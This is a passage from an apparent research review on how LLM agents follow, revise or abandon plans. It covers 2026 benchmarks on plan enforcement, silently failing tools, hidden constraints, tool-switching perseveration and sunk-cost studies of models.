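On ALFWorld, Qwen kept the structure in 24% of runs but completed the task in 54%, so at least about 30% of all runs succeeded without keeping it. That is more than half of the successes, which supports the first prediction, that competent agents routinely depart from their plans. The paper does not test this directly by comparing success rates between the runs that kept the structure and those that did not.

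### What enforcement added

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed. In the last four columns, the scaffold used the same kind of plan for every task, whatever the model would have chosen.

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan as text | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
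| ALFWorld | Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
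| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 21.1 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
| WebArena | Gemma | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 |

A plan in the prompt made little difference. It raised the success rate in six of the twelve rows and lowered it in the other six, by at most five percentage points in any row.

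The headline gains compare the plan as text with the enforced mode that worked best for DeepSeek, which was search on ALFWorld and hierarchical on SWE-bench. When DeepSeek chose the mode itself, it completed 72.1% of the ALFWorld tasks and 41.5% of the SWE-bench issues. Both results still beat the plan as text, and enforcing the model's own choice did so in ten of the twelve rows.

The models showed no sign of matching the mode to the task. When Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, its success rate hardly changed. Better choices might not have helped much, because three attempts with the best mode solved about as many tasks as one attempt with each of the four modes.

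Comparing the plan as text with the predefined mode better isolates the effect of enforcement, since both make one attempt and neither has a replanner. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the predefined mode left DeepSeek's score unchanged and raised Qwen's by about 3 points and Gemma's by about 14. Gemma had the lowest scores without a plan on three of the benchmarks. DeepSeek's average did not change because slight or moderate gains on three benchmarks were offset by a ten-point drop on WebArena.

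A weaker model may benefit because it is more likely to lose its place in a long prompt. *TAPE* (2026), which describes another system for constraining agents, points out that a language model generates text partly at random, so it can work out the right action and then produce a different one. A scaffold that allowed only the planned action would prevent this, but the predefined executor is much more permissive.

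### How strictly the executors enforce a plan

On ALFWorld and SWE-bench, the instructions for the predefined executor describe the current step as "a HINT, not a rigid script". If the step does not match what the task needs, the model should ignore it and do what is needed. The workers in the hierarchical mode and the agents in the search mode receive nearly the same instruction. In the predefined and hierarchical modes, the software controls which step the model sees next, but the model chooses how to act on it.

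Enforcement can be much stricter than this. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write a complete sequence of actions from the request alone. The scaffold then runs the sequence without calling the model at every step, though a failed step can trigger a new plan. This is close to treating the plan as a program, and to how PLANEX directed its robot. In the predefined executor of Oota and colleagues, the model observes its surroundings and reconsiders before it acts, which is closer to Agre and Chapman's idea of using a plan as a resource.

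On SWE-bench, the agents did not get far through their enforced plans. With predefined plans, DeepSeek completed an average of 1.4 of 4.8 steps. With hierarchical plans, it completed an average of 2.0 of 13.7 actions and finished the whole plan in 0.5% of runs, yet it solved the most issues in this mode. These figures come from a single seed, but the shortfall is so large that finishing the plans cannot explain DeepSeek's success with them.

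The benefit may come from working on one small piece at a time, with the overall task restated at each handover. That would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that regular reminders of the plan helped even agents that did not follow it more closely as a result. Or the hierarchical mode may help simply because it generally calls the model more often and generates more text than a ReAct loop. Oota and colleagues point out that more text did not always bring more success, but they did not test a ReAct agent with as many model calls as the hierarchical mode used.

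### Fixed plans compared with revised plans

Comparing the predefined and sequential modes comes closest to testing the older dispute about plans, because the predefined mode never changes its list of steps and the sequential mode can change it after every step. Neither was clearly better, although the sequential mode scored higher in seven of the twelve rows, and its average advantage was about one percentage point.

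Revision helped all three models on ALFWorld by 4 to 11 points, probably because the agent does not know where anything is when it writes the plan. On SWE-bench, Qwen did better with a fixed list by 6 points and Gemma by 8. DeepSeek did better with revision on every benchmark, but by less than 3 points except on ALFWorld.

The two modes are hard to compare directly because their instructions also differed. The predefined executor could ignore a step that did not fit, but its list stayed fixed. The sequential executor's instructions gave no such permission, and it relied on the replanner to change the list afterwards. A predefined plan could have up to eight steps, while the suggested length for a sequential plan was two to five. A cleaner experiment would vary the permission to ignore a step separately from the permission to rewrite the list.

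On SWE-bench, the agents also got little new information that could prompt a revision, because Oota and colleagues blocked them from running tests. An agent could read and edit the code but could not find out whether an edit worked. This restriction and the limit of 24 actions probably reduced success by much more than any planning mode increased it. According to the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash solves 73.7% to 79.0% of the same issues with a shell, a file editor and up to 500 steps. In Oota and colleagues' experiment, it solved 38.4% without a plan. Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company develops Qwen, reported 73.4% for the Qwen model in April 2026, compared with 17.9% in the experiment, but it reported only 17.4% for Gemma.

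Those evaluations differ from this one in other ways too, but *GameASG-Bench* (2026) isolates the effect of tools in an experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model completed 18 of 47 game-building tasks with full access to its tools and between 6 and 9 with restricted access. An agent that can run its code has better grounds for deciding when to depart from its plan. The SWE-bench results therefore do not show how closely an agent should follow its plan when it can test its work.

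### Whether search wins by trying several times

Search was the best mode for DeepSeek and Qwen on every benchmark except SWE-bench. It averaged 3.35 attempts per task, and the extra attempts alone could explain its advantage. To test this, Oota and colleagues ran the plain ReAct agent three times on each task and had the same kind of judge choose among the results. They also measured how often at least one of the three runs succeeded, which is the success rate a perfect judge would achieve.

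| Benchmark | Model | One ReAct run | Three runs with judge | Three runs with perfect judge | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 53.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 17.9 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 29.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen | 33.2 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 57.7 |

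On SWE-bench, three ordinary runs did as well as search, so the plans added nothing beyond what repeated runs could achieve. On ALFWorld, extra attempts explain only a small part of DeepSeek's gain, since the ReAct agent would have been more than 30 points behind even with a perfect judge. WebArena falls in between, because search beat the three judged runs by 13 to 19 points but also made nearly four attempts per task.

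The variety of the plans may account for much of the gain on ALFWorld. The search planner has to propose attempts that really differ, such as looking for the tomato in the fridge in one and on the countertop in another. A ReAct agent that starts again without a plan may look in the same wrong places each time. If variety explains the gain, the plans help by suggesting different things to try, and the agent can still ignore a plan when the kitchen differs from what the plan assumed. An experiment could test this by giving the ReAct agent a different hint on each attempt and changing nothing else.

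Search also depends on being able to start over. The scaffold resets the kitchen or the code before each attempt, so a failed attempt uses up only time and computation. The agent booking a restaurant can't reset its environment, so four attempts could leave it with four reservations and several sets of invitations.

### Good plans and failed execution

Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. The ratings were almost unrelated to success, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. In the ReAct condition, DeepSeek completed fewer than half of the tasks even though its plans averaged 2.84. Defenders of planning would expect agents to fail mainly because their plans are poor. These results are only modest evidence against that view, because most ratings were close to the maximum, which makes a strong correlation unlikely.

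One ReAct run on ALFWorld shows that an agent with an adequate plan may still have to work out how to carry out a step. The plan was to find a tomato, heat it in the microwave and put it in the bin. The agent tried the fridge, then took a tomato from the countertop and put it in the microwave, as a person would. It issued the heat command, opened and closed the door, and tried to use the microwave. None of this completed the step, apparently because the simulator requires the agent to be holding whatever it heats. Eventually the agent took the tomato out and issued the heat command again.

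*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) measured this kind of difficulty by giving agents plans based on human annotations for 104 tasks on live websites. In the original benchmark, experts had marked the points an agent must pass through to complete each task. A model turned these points into short lists of subgoals, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand. GPT-5 nano then tried to carry out each subgoal by clicking, typing, searching and following links.

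Even with these plans, it completed only 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. These results are good evidence for the fourth prediction, that much of the failure lies in relating the plan to the situation. In one case the subgoal was to filter a list by the safety department, but the agent clicked a button marked "Safety" that led to a page about the company's safety practices.

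Other failures had less to do with interpretation. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the links it tried to open directly did not exist. In a task about the Great Escape amusement park, the agent opened the deals for a different park, Great Adventure. It then tried three times to select Great Escape from a menu and failed. The first mistake was about which park the plan meant, but the failed selections could be due to a fault in the tool that operates menus.

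Aghzal and colleagues also tried something like the bar codes that Agre and Chapman imagined. When the model had to describe both an action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list of valid actions. The list ensured that the button existed, but the model still had to work out which button the plan meant, and when it was unsure it tended to choose an arbitrary number.

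### Detailed plans and revised plans

The human-based plans were also coarser than GPT-5 nano's, averaging 3.0 subgoals compared with 5.5 for the model's plans in ordinary English, and agents carried them out more successfully. The model seldom left out a necessary step, but it often added steps that relied on assumptions about the website, such as that it had a filter for clearance items. The coarser plans' greater success fits Suchman's claim that vagueness can be useful in a plan. But more detail sometimes helped. In 68% of the cases where the model had split a human step into smaller ones, the split made a previously unexecutable step executable.

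The model also wrote plans in PDDL, a formal planning language descended from STRIPS that specifies each action's preconditions and effects. These plans were shorter, at 4.4 subgoals, and worked almost as well as the human-based plans. A formal notation can evidently lead to a coarse plan, which neither side of the older dispute would have predicted.

When an agent repeatedly failed to achieve a subgoal, Aghzal and colleagues let the model replan once, either continuing from the last subgoal it had achieved or starting again. Success rose substantially for GPT-5 nano, although its new plans resembled the human-based ones less. The share of human steps they matched exactly fell from 61% to 56% for plans in English and from 68% to 59% for plans in PDDL. The researchers infer that exploring the website made the plans easier to carry out. Part of the fall in matches could also come from the instructions,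 which told the model to omit completed steps when continuing an old plan.

Replanning also gave the agent a second attempt, and extra attempts can help even when there is no plan to revise. On WebArena, the chance that at least one of DeepSeek's ReAct runs succeeded rose from 45.5% with one run to 59.4% with three. Aghzal and colleagues did not include a control in which the agent tried the original plan again, so it is unclear how much the revised plan helped. Their success rates also depend on GPT-5 nano's judgments, which matched a human check in 43 of 50 cases.

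Web agents have improved since these experiments. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (November 2026) listed scores of about 61% to 69% for six models on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena. Those scores do not separate planning from execution, so it is unclear whether agents still fail mostly in carrying out good plans. Repeating the test with human-based plans and a current model would show whether they do.

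## Tools that fail or mislead in the middle of a task

Researchers who test agents on live websites cannot easily control what goes wrong. In several benchmarks from 2026, researchers introduce problems deliberately, so they know when an agent's approach stops working and whether another one is still available. To recover, the agent has to notice the problem and then find another way to finish the task. An error message makes the problem easy to notice, so comparing failures with and without one helps to separate difficulty noticing the problem from difficulty finding another way.

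### Blocked tools in a simulated shop

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 327 tasks in a simulated retail business. In a typical task, the agent gets the number of a delivery attempt and must find which account paid for the order. No tool connects the two directly. One solution takes eight tool calls, going from the delivery attempt to the shipment, the order, the return request, the review of the return, the refund, the payment authorisation, the payment attempt and finally the account.

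The library contains 1,665 tools, but an agent sees only those it finds by searching, up to 30 at a time. Only 185 tools in the library work properly. Another 925 are unreliable copies whose descriptions mention the problem, and the rest are replacements for blocked tools. Every task needs at least five tool calls, and the agent has 100 steps for searching, calling tools and answering.

Before a blocked run, the researchers choose some tools that lie on the routes to the answer. If a search would have found one of these, it returns replacements instead, which come in three kinds:

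- An explicit failure looks like the original tool but returns an error message.
- An implicit failure also looks like the original but returns an impossible value, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund.
- A misleading tool does something related but different, and its description says so.

Blocked tasks remain solvable, with one or two routes left open in the main setting, and the agent's instructions guarantee that a solution exists. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks without blocking, about 30% with one route left, and 11.36% when that route was the longest one. The last figure reflects both blocking and route length, because tasks with longer solutions were harder even without blocking. An agent that had only ever seen the long route might also have failed most of the time. On unblocked tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.06% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.08%, both more than GPT-5.4.

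To find out which kind of failure did the most damage, the researchers blocked the same tools each time and changed only how the replacements behaved. All four models compared were least accurate when the failures were silent. When the researchers mixed the three kinds of failure, agents that called a silently failing tool passed its false value on to a later tool in 42.2% of cases. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 55.9%. Agents never passed on an error message in this way, and they seldom called the misleading tools.

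The software rejects later calls that contain a value from an unreliable tool, so the agent often got a hint eventually, even about these failures. It then had to work out which earlier result was wrong.

### One failure, step by step

GPT-5.4 attempted the delivery task described above with some of its tools blocked. By step 25 it had found the refund. The run then ended as follows:

1. At step 26, the agent used the refund number to find the payment authorisation.
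2. At step 27, it used the authorisation to find the payment method.
3. At step 28, it asked for the account number belonging to that payment method. The tool returned an error message saying that the service was temporarily unavailable.
4. At step 29, it tried another version of the same tool, which returned "aaabbbundefined".
5. At step 30, it submitted "aaabbbundefined" as the account number. The correct answer was "acct_tok_4242".

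It was reasonable for the agent to try another version of the tool, as its instructions recommended, but not to submit the result. The agent had just seen one tool for this job fail, and many programs print "undefined" when a value is missing. It also had 70 steps left. In the unblocked version of the task, an agent can go from the authorisation to the payment attempt and from there to the account. The published log does not show whether blocking had closed that route, but at least one route was still open.

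The benchmark recorded the agent as having reached the right type of information because it had called a tool for finding account numbers and received a value. The paper sensor gave the same sort of false confirmation in the copier's garden path. But here the agent could see the value, and a moment's thought would have been enough to catch the mistake.

### Error messages and corrupted results

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that more cleanly separates noticing a fault from rerouting around it. It has 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price, converting it to another currency and emailing the result. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. A fault either produces an error message or corrupts the result, and it affects either the first call to a tool or every call.

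If only the first call fails, the agent can call the tool again. If every call fails, it has to use other tools, or stop and report the problem if there are none. Of the runs with a fault, the recovery rate is the share in which the agent responded in one of these valid ways, whether or not it completed the task. The table gives the average rate for nine models whose instructions included a warning that tools might fail.

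| What the tool returns | First call only | Every call |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Corrupted result | 27.7% | 17.6% |

In the first column, calling the tool again fixes both kinds of fault, so the 54-point drop comes mainly from agents failing to notice the corruption or act on it. In the first row, agents receive a message about the fault in both cases, so the 43-point drop comes mainly from having to find another route or recognise that none exists.

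If an agent that notices a corrupted result retries as successfully as one that sees an error message, agents noticed roughly 34% of the corrupted results (27.7/81.4). If they also noticed 34% of the permanent corruptions, and then recovered as often as they did from permanent errors, they would recover in about 13% of those runs (0.34 × 38.1%). The actual figure was 17.6%, perhaps because agents are more likely to notice a problem when a tool returns nonsense twice.

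How hard it is to work around a failed tool depends a great deal on the kind of alternative available. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered from 72.6% of permanent errors on tasks where it could directly replace the failed tool, but from only 41.0% where the alternatives were different sequences of several tools.

Agents can also respond badly to faults they notice. In one published case, a model recognised that a date-conversion tool kept returning corrupted data but still called the next tool. The task offered no alternative, so the model should have stopped.

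The warning helped some models considerably. When the first result was corrupted, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks with ordinary instructions and 43.25% with the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 5.75% to 27.75%. These models could evidently recognise many of the corrupted results but did not examine them closely unless told to.

PLANEX, the program that executed Shakey's plans, could check only the facts that its planner had listed. The warning in ToolMaze is a general instruction to consider whether the data is "coherent and usable for the next step", so the agent must work out what that means for a share price or a hotel booking. The warning helped, which counts against the idea that a designer must write out every condition. But it left most of the problem unsolved, since the same two models still fell far short of the more than 70% of tasks they completed when nothing went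 wrong.

Ordinary silent failures would probably be harder to notice. Zhu and colleagues deliberately made the corruption detectable by common sense, using signs such as negative prices or a confirmed booking with no booking number. If a restaurant's website recorded the wrong Friday, the result would look normal.

Other features of the experiment may have made agents look worse than they are. Both sets of instructions told the agent never to replace a tool result with its own knowledge, which could discourage it from questioning a result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) also reports a flaw in ToolMaze's scaffold. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the scaffold ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the agent's history, so the model later treated the other calls as if they had run. This flaw probably lowered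 scores overall, but it seems unlikely to explain why corrupted results did so much more damage than error messages.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that increasing model size alone will not solve the problem. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in ordinary success but only 4.88 points in recovery. Six models from several developers are limited evidence for a trend, and newer models have since been released. The effect of the warning suggests that instructions, and perhaps training, could improve recovery faster than increasing size does.

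### Does this confirm the prediction?

The second prediction was that an agent bound to its plan fails most when a surprise triggers none of the plan's checks. Part of this prediction holds up well, since silent failures hurt more than announced ones for all nine models in ToolMaze and all four in the *PlanBench-XL* comparison.

The part of the prediction about plans remains untested, because neither benchmark gives agents a written plan or software that enforces one, despite the name *PlanBench-XL*. The agents choose one step at a time, much as in a ReAct loop, and still build on nonsensical tool results. A general tendency to trust tools would explain this. That tendency is often sensible, because most tools work most of the time and checking every result takes effort, but rejecting "tuna" as a refund status takes almost no effort. Repeating Oota and colleagues' three-way comparison with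 faults planted in the tools would show whether a plan makes the problem worse.

### When the agent knows that something is wrong

In an experiment in *PlanBench-XL*, most models improved by less than five percentage points when they were told that they had answered incorrectly. Whenever an agent submitted a wrong answer in a blocked task, the researchers told it that the answer seemed to be incorrect and that it should continue exploring, up to five times per task. But the message did not identify the faulty tool, so the agent still had to find out where it had gone wrong.

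In failed runs with blocking, the agents had already found at least one useful tool before 71.1% of the calls that made no progress. The figure without blocking was 78.0%, so choosing badly among known tools seems to be a general weakness of these agents rather than a reaction to surprises. They tended to use tools from their latest searches, even when they had found a better one earlier.

Models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 ended about 80% of its failed blocked runs by saying it could not find the answer, even though one was guaranteed to exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching until its steps ran out, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 usually submitted a wrong value. The benchmark scores these failures equally, but for someone tracing a payment, GPT-5.4's admission is much less harmful than a wrong account number. An agent that gives up early is also not obviously over-committed,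 since it abandons the task along with the failed approach.

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes every surprise explicit. The benchmark has 307 household tasks, each with hidden constraints from the world and from the user. If the task is to remove wrinkles from a suit, for example, the house might have no iron, and the user might be worried about tools that produce a lot of heat. The main setting has about 20 constraints of each kind per task.

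The agent proposes a complete plan. Language models check it against the hidden list of constraints, and a simulated user tells the agent which ones the plan violates. The agent then revises the plan. The run ends when a plan violates no constraints, when the agent reaches the turn limit, or when it goes two turns without encountering a new constraint. A successful plan must also score well for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

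GPT-5 did best, succeeding on 67.75% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on only 34.53%, although it reached a plan that satisfied every constraint on 91.21%. So on more than half of the tasks, its final plan met the constraints but was not good enough in other respects. Similarly, someone who rules out the iron, the steamer and the hot shower may end up with a permissible plan that leaves the suit wrinkled.

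When the researchers repeated all the known constraints at every turn, more plans satisfied them, but accuracy rose by less than 3% for three of the four models tested, so forgetting the constraints was not the main problem. Telling the agent which aspect of its plan was weak raised accuracy by around 10%, but many of the revised plans broke constraints that the earlier ones had satisfied.

Models that ran into more constraints per turn tended to succeed more often, with correlations of about 0.9. Liu, Qian and colleagues suggest that these models propose more varied plans after each setback. That would fit the study by Oota and colleagues, where variety also seemed to help with household tasks.

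These results show that agents can fail to find a good alternative even when they know exactly what is wrong. They are weaker evidence that agents have trouble changing plans, because a task with forty constraints is hard for anyone, and agents did worse as the total number grew. A stricter test would give some agents the complete list of constraints at the start. If those agents did just as badly, the constraints themselves would be the problem, rather than having to adapt to them.

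### Events that arrive while the agent works

In the benchmarks described so far, nothing happens unless the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone on which messages, emails and other events arrive while the agent is working. Time passes even while the model is generating its next action. The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios, and the agent can use 101 tools across 12 apps. In one scenario, the agent has to ask the user's colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

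GPT-5, set to reason at length, had the best overall score at 42%, but it failed on tasks with tight time limits. Deliberation takes time, which is the problem that concerned Bratman and colleagues. Kimi K2, the best open model, scored 21%. All these scores are for models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the best agents of late 2026 can do. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) includes 128 of its scenarios.

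*Gaia2* notifies agents of important events, so they don't have to watch for them. Before each call to the model, the scaffold adds any new notifications to the context, and the standard setting always includes those with high priority. An experimenter can change this setting without changing the events, so that the same message from a colleague either appears in the agent's context or stays in an inbox until the agent checks it. Comparing the two cases would be a good test of how much agents depend on notifications, and it would avoid the nonsense values of the other two benchmarks.

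*Gaia2* also comes closest to offering opportunities as well as obstacles. In one task, the user plans to view a property with a friend, Kaida, and asks the agent to update the calendar if she suggests another property or time. Kaida's reply might improve on the original arrangement, but the user has already told the agent to expect such a reply and what to do about it. The reply is therefore more like the conditions PLANEX monitored than like Agre and Chapman's pen on the desk.

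In the other three benchmarks, tools break or constraints rule out options, but nothing makes the task easier than the agent expected. They therefore provide no evidence on the third prediction, that plan-bound agents miss opportunities more than they miss obstacles. A small change to *PlanBench-XL* could provide some. Halfway through a run, a search could return a new tool that leads directly from the order to the account number, while the longer route still works. Agents that overlook useful tools in their own search results might well overlook this one too.

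## Persisting with a tool or project that no longer pays

In the benchmarks with faulty tools, each task ended before an agent could get used to a tool. In a longer session, an agent can repeat a method until it becomes routine and then keep using it after it stops working. It might also continue with a failing project because of the work it has already done. Both kinds of persistence can occur without a written plan, so either could explain behaviour that looks like over-commitment to a plan.

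### From sorting cards to choosing tools

Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, to study persistence with an old routine. The participant matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. The experimenter doesn't reveal the rule, only whether each match is right. After a run of correct matches, the experimenter changes the rule without warning.

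*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which applies the test to language models, distinguishes two errors. A perseverative response follows a rule that feedback has already ruled out. A failure to maintain set occurs when the participant finds the right rule and then stops following it. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) describes an earlier text version of the test, on which every model was much less accurate than people. The models did not make fewer perseverative errors as they gained experience with the new rule.

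*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) replaces the cards with tools. In the main experiment, an agent handles a series of scheduling requests, such as finding a time for two people to meet on Tuesday morning. It can search for a time with any of fifteen tools, divided into three groups of five. The tools take the same inputs and return results in the same format, differing only in their names and descriptions. Only one group works at any moment, and calls to the other two return a bare failure message. The agent learns that a call has failed, but nobody tells it that the whole group has stopped working or which group works now.

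The schedule lasts up to 90 turns, with one request per turn. Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B from turn 16 to turn 40. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three branches. In one, A works again; in another, C works for the first time; and in the third, B keeps working. After turn 65, the first two branches each split into three again. The branch where nothing changes is a control, which shows how the agent would have behaved at that stage of a long session without a change.

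Ye uses four main measures:

- Target share is the fraction of the agent's time-finding calls that go to the working group during one stretch of the schedule.
- Set-shifting accuracy is the product of the target shares in every stretch after a scheduled change point.
- Completion rate is the fraction of turns on which the agent calls at least one working tool, gathers the required supporting information and takes no forbidden action, such as sending an email without permission.
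- Single-routine rate is the fraction of stretches in which the agent calls the same combination of groups every time it looks for a slot.

Suppose B works in the first stretch and C works in the second. One agent calls a tool from each on every turn. Its target share is 0.5 in both stretches, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, even though it completes every task if it handles the rest of the request properly. A second agent calls only B in the first stretch and takes half of the second stretch to switch to C. Its target shares are 1 and 0.5, so its accuracy is 0.5, twice the first agent's, although it fails half the tasks in the second stretch. The single-routine rate is 100% for the first agent and 50% for the second.

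### How the models responded

The table shows what happened after turn 40, over 16 runs per model. The accuracy column covers the branch in which C took over.

| Model | Accuracy, C takes over | Completion, B still works | Completion, A works again | Completion, C takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.15 | 80% | 74% | 39% |
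| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.06 | 100% | 99% | 60% |

GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks after the change to C, though its accuracy was less than half of DeepSeek's. Like the first agent in the example, it usually called the working group together with one or both of the others, which led to many unnecessary calls. These would matter if tools were slow or expensive. Its accuracy was only 0.28 even when B went on working, so the low score can't be a sign of persisting with a failed tool. It also varied its combinations and kept to a single routine in only 9% of stretches.

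DeepSeek tended to choose a group of tools early and stay with it. In one published run, it settled on group A at the start and was still calling only that group at turn 65, fifty turns after A had stopped working. At turn 41 it tried two of A's tools, noted "All failed", and chose a time from the free slots listed by a separate time-zone comparison tool. It then drafted an email proposing 1:30 p.m. In another run, DeepSeek found the working group and proposed the same time. The benchmark counted this persistence as a failure, but the agent had little reason to think it was harming the user.

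MiMo's published failure has a different explanation. Its tools returned "false" when they failed, and the agent took this to mean that nobody was free that morning. It tried several more tools from A and B, then drafted an email saying nobody was available. Misreading a tool error in this way is the sort of failure the fourth prediction describes.

Ye also checked whether agents had settled on B before it stopped working, since otherwise they had no routine to persist with. Just before the change, DeepSeek sent at least 80% of its calls to B in 12 of 16 runs, and Gemini did so in 10. When those runs later missed the working group C, DeepSeek went back to B 100% of the time and Gemini 93%, which is the classic perseverative error. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so most of its trouble came from never forming a reliable routine.

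Clearer error messages did little to help. When Ye reran one branch with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable, accuracy hardly changed for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek. Two of DeepSeek's four runs scored close to zero with either message. The word "temporarily" gives an agent some reason to retry the tool, but not enough to justify doing so for 25 turns in a row.

### An instruction to switch

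Ye then added a paragraph to the prompt instructing the agent to reuse the tool that had just succeeded, switch groups as soon as a tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. Averaged over all nine branches, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32.

GPT-5.5's rise in target share exaggerates how much better it adapted, because telling an agent not to mix groups raises that share directly, and GPT-5.5 had been completing most tasks while mixing them. A better measure of adaptation is the share of turns on which an agent missed the working group altogether. After changes to C, the instruction reduced this share from 18% to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 36% to zero for DeepSeek. DeepSeek could evidently switch within a single turn once told to, so its earlier persistence was not due to an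 inability to switch. MiMo missed the working group more often with the instruction than without it.

Ordinary descriptions of the tools also had a strong effect. In a separate experiment with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but 1.15 on average when they were described as rival providers. How widely an agent spreads its calls therefore depends on what it reads about the tools as well as on its experience with them.

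Nearly all of this evidence comes from one scaffold, Hermes Agent, with at most 16 runs per model and only eight for the added instruction. Three of the models showed the same patterns in a second scaffold, but with only four runs each. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99% of tasks after changes to C, much as GPT-5.5 did by calling several groups, but it had only six runs. The tools were simulated and either always worked or always failed, whereas a real service often degrades gradually.

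### Money already spent

People also keep investing in a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. This tendency is called escalation of commitment, and economists describe a similar one as the sunk-cost fallacy. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw found that people playing a business executive gave a failing division the most money when they had chosen it themselves.

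*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated Staw's study with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a financial executive who had invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions, or who had inherited that decision from a predecessor. It then learned how the division had done over five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Each combination of responsibility and outcome had 500 trials. After bad results, the model gave the original division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first decision itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, it gave about $14 million in both cases. The model's allocations depended mainly on the results, and the small effect of responsibility was the opposite of what Staw found.

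In a second study, the model advised a vice-president who had already decided how to invest. After bad results, it never endorsed a plan to put more money into the same division. But it endorsed moving the money elsewhere only 12.6% of the time, so it may have been reluctant to approve any plan.

Barkett and colleagues found much more escalation in their other two studies, but those results are harder to interpret. Two copies of the model escalated in 99.2% of trials when they discussed the decision as equals, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other advised. The published figures are inconsistent. The averages for the two groups imply that 73% of the money went to one of the divisions overall, but the paper gives 49%.

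The last study cast the model as an executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. He was going through a divorce, had college fees to pay, and held stock options tied to that division. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. The study did not test an executive who had the same worries but no history with the division. The stock options also gave him a selfish reason to support it, unrelated to past spending.

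A model may also act out a scenario it recognises. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this by running classic psychology experiments with and without naming them in the prompt. In one experiment, several scripted participants gave an obviously wrong answer before the model's turn. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never agreed with them when the prompt presented an ordinary group task, but it did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the conformity experiment. o4-mini may similarly have been acting out a part, since it was given a detailed character with strong motives to cling to a pet project.

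Sunk cost was the exception in Bose's results. The model decided whether to continue or abandon a project, with or without a sentence about earlier investment. The sentence had no effect in nine of twelve conditions and an effect of less than two percentage points in the others, compared with about 35 points in people. Naming the experiment didn't produce the effect either. But the scenarios stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. An agent in the middle of a task has to work that out for itself, and it may persist because it fails to.

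### Half-filled nets and repeated failures

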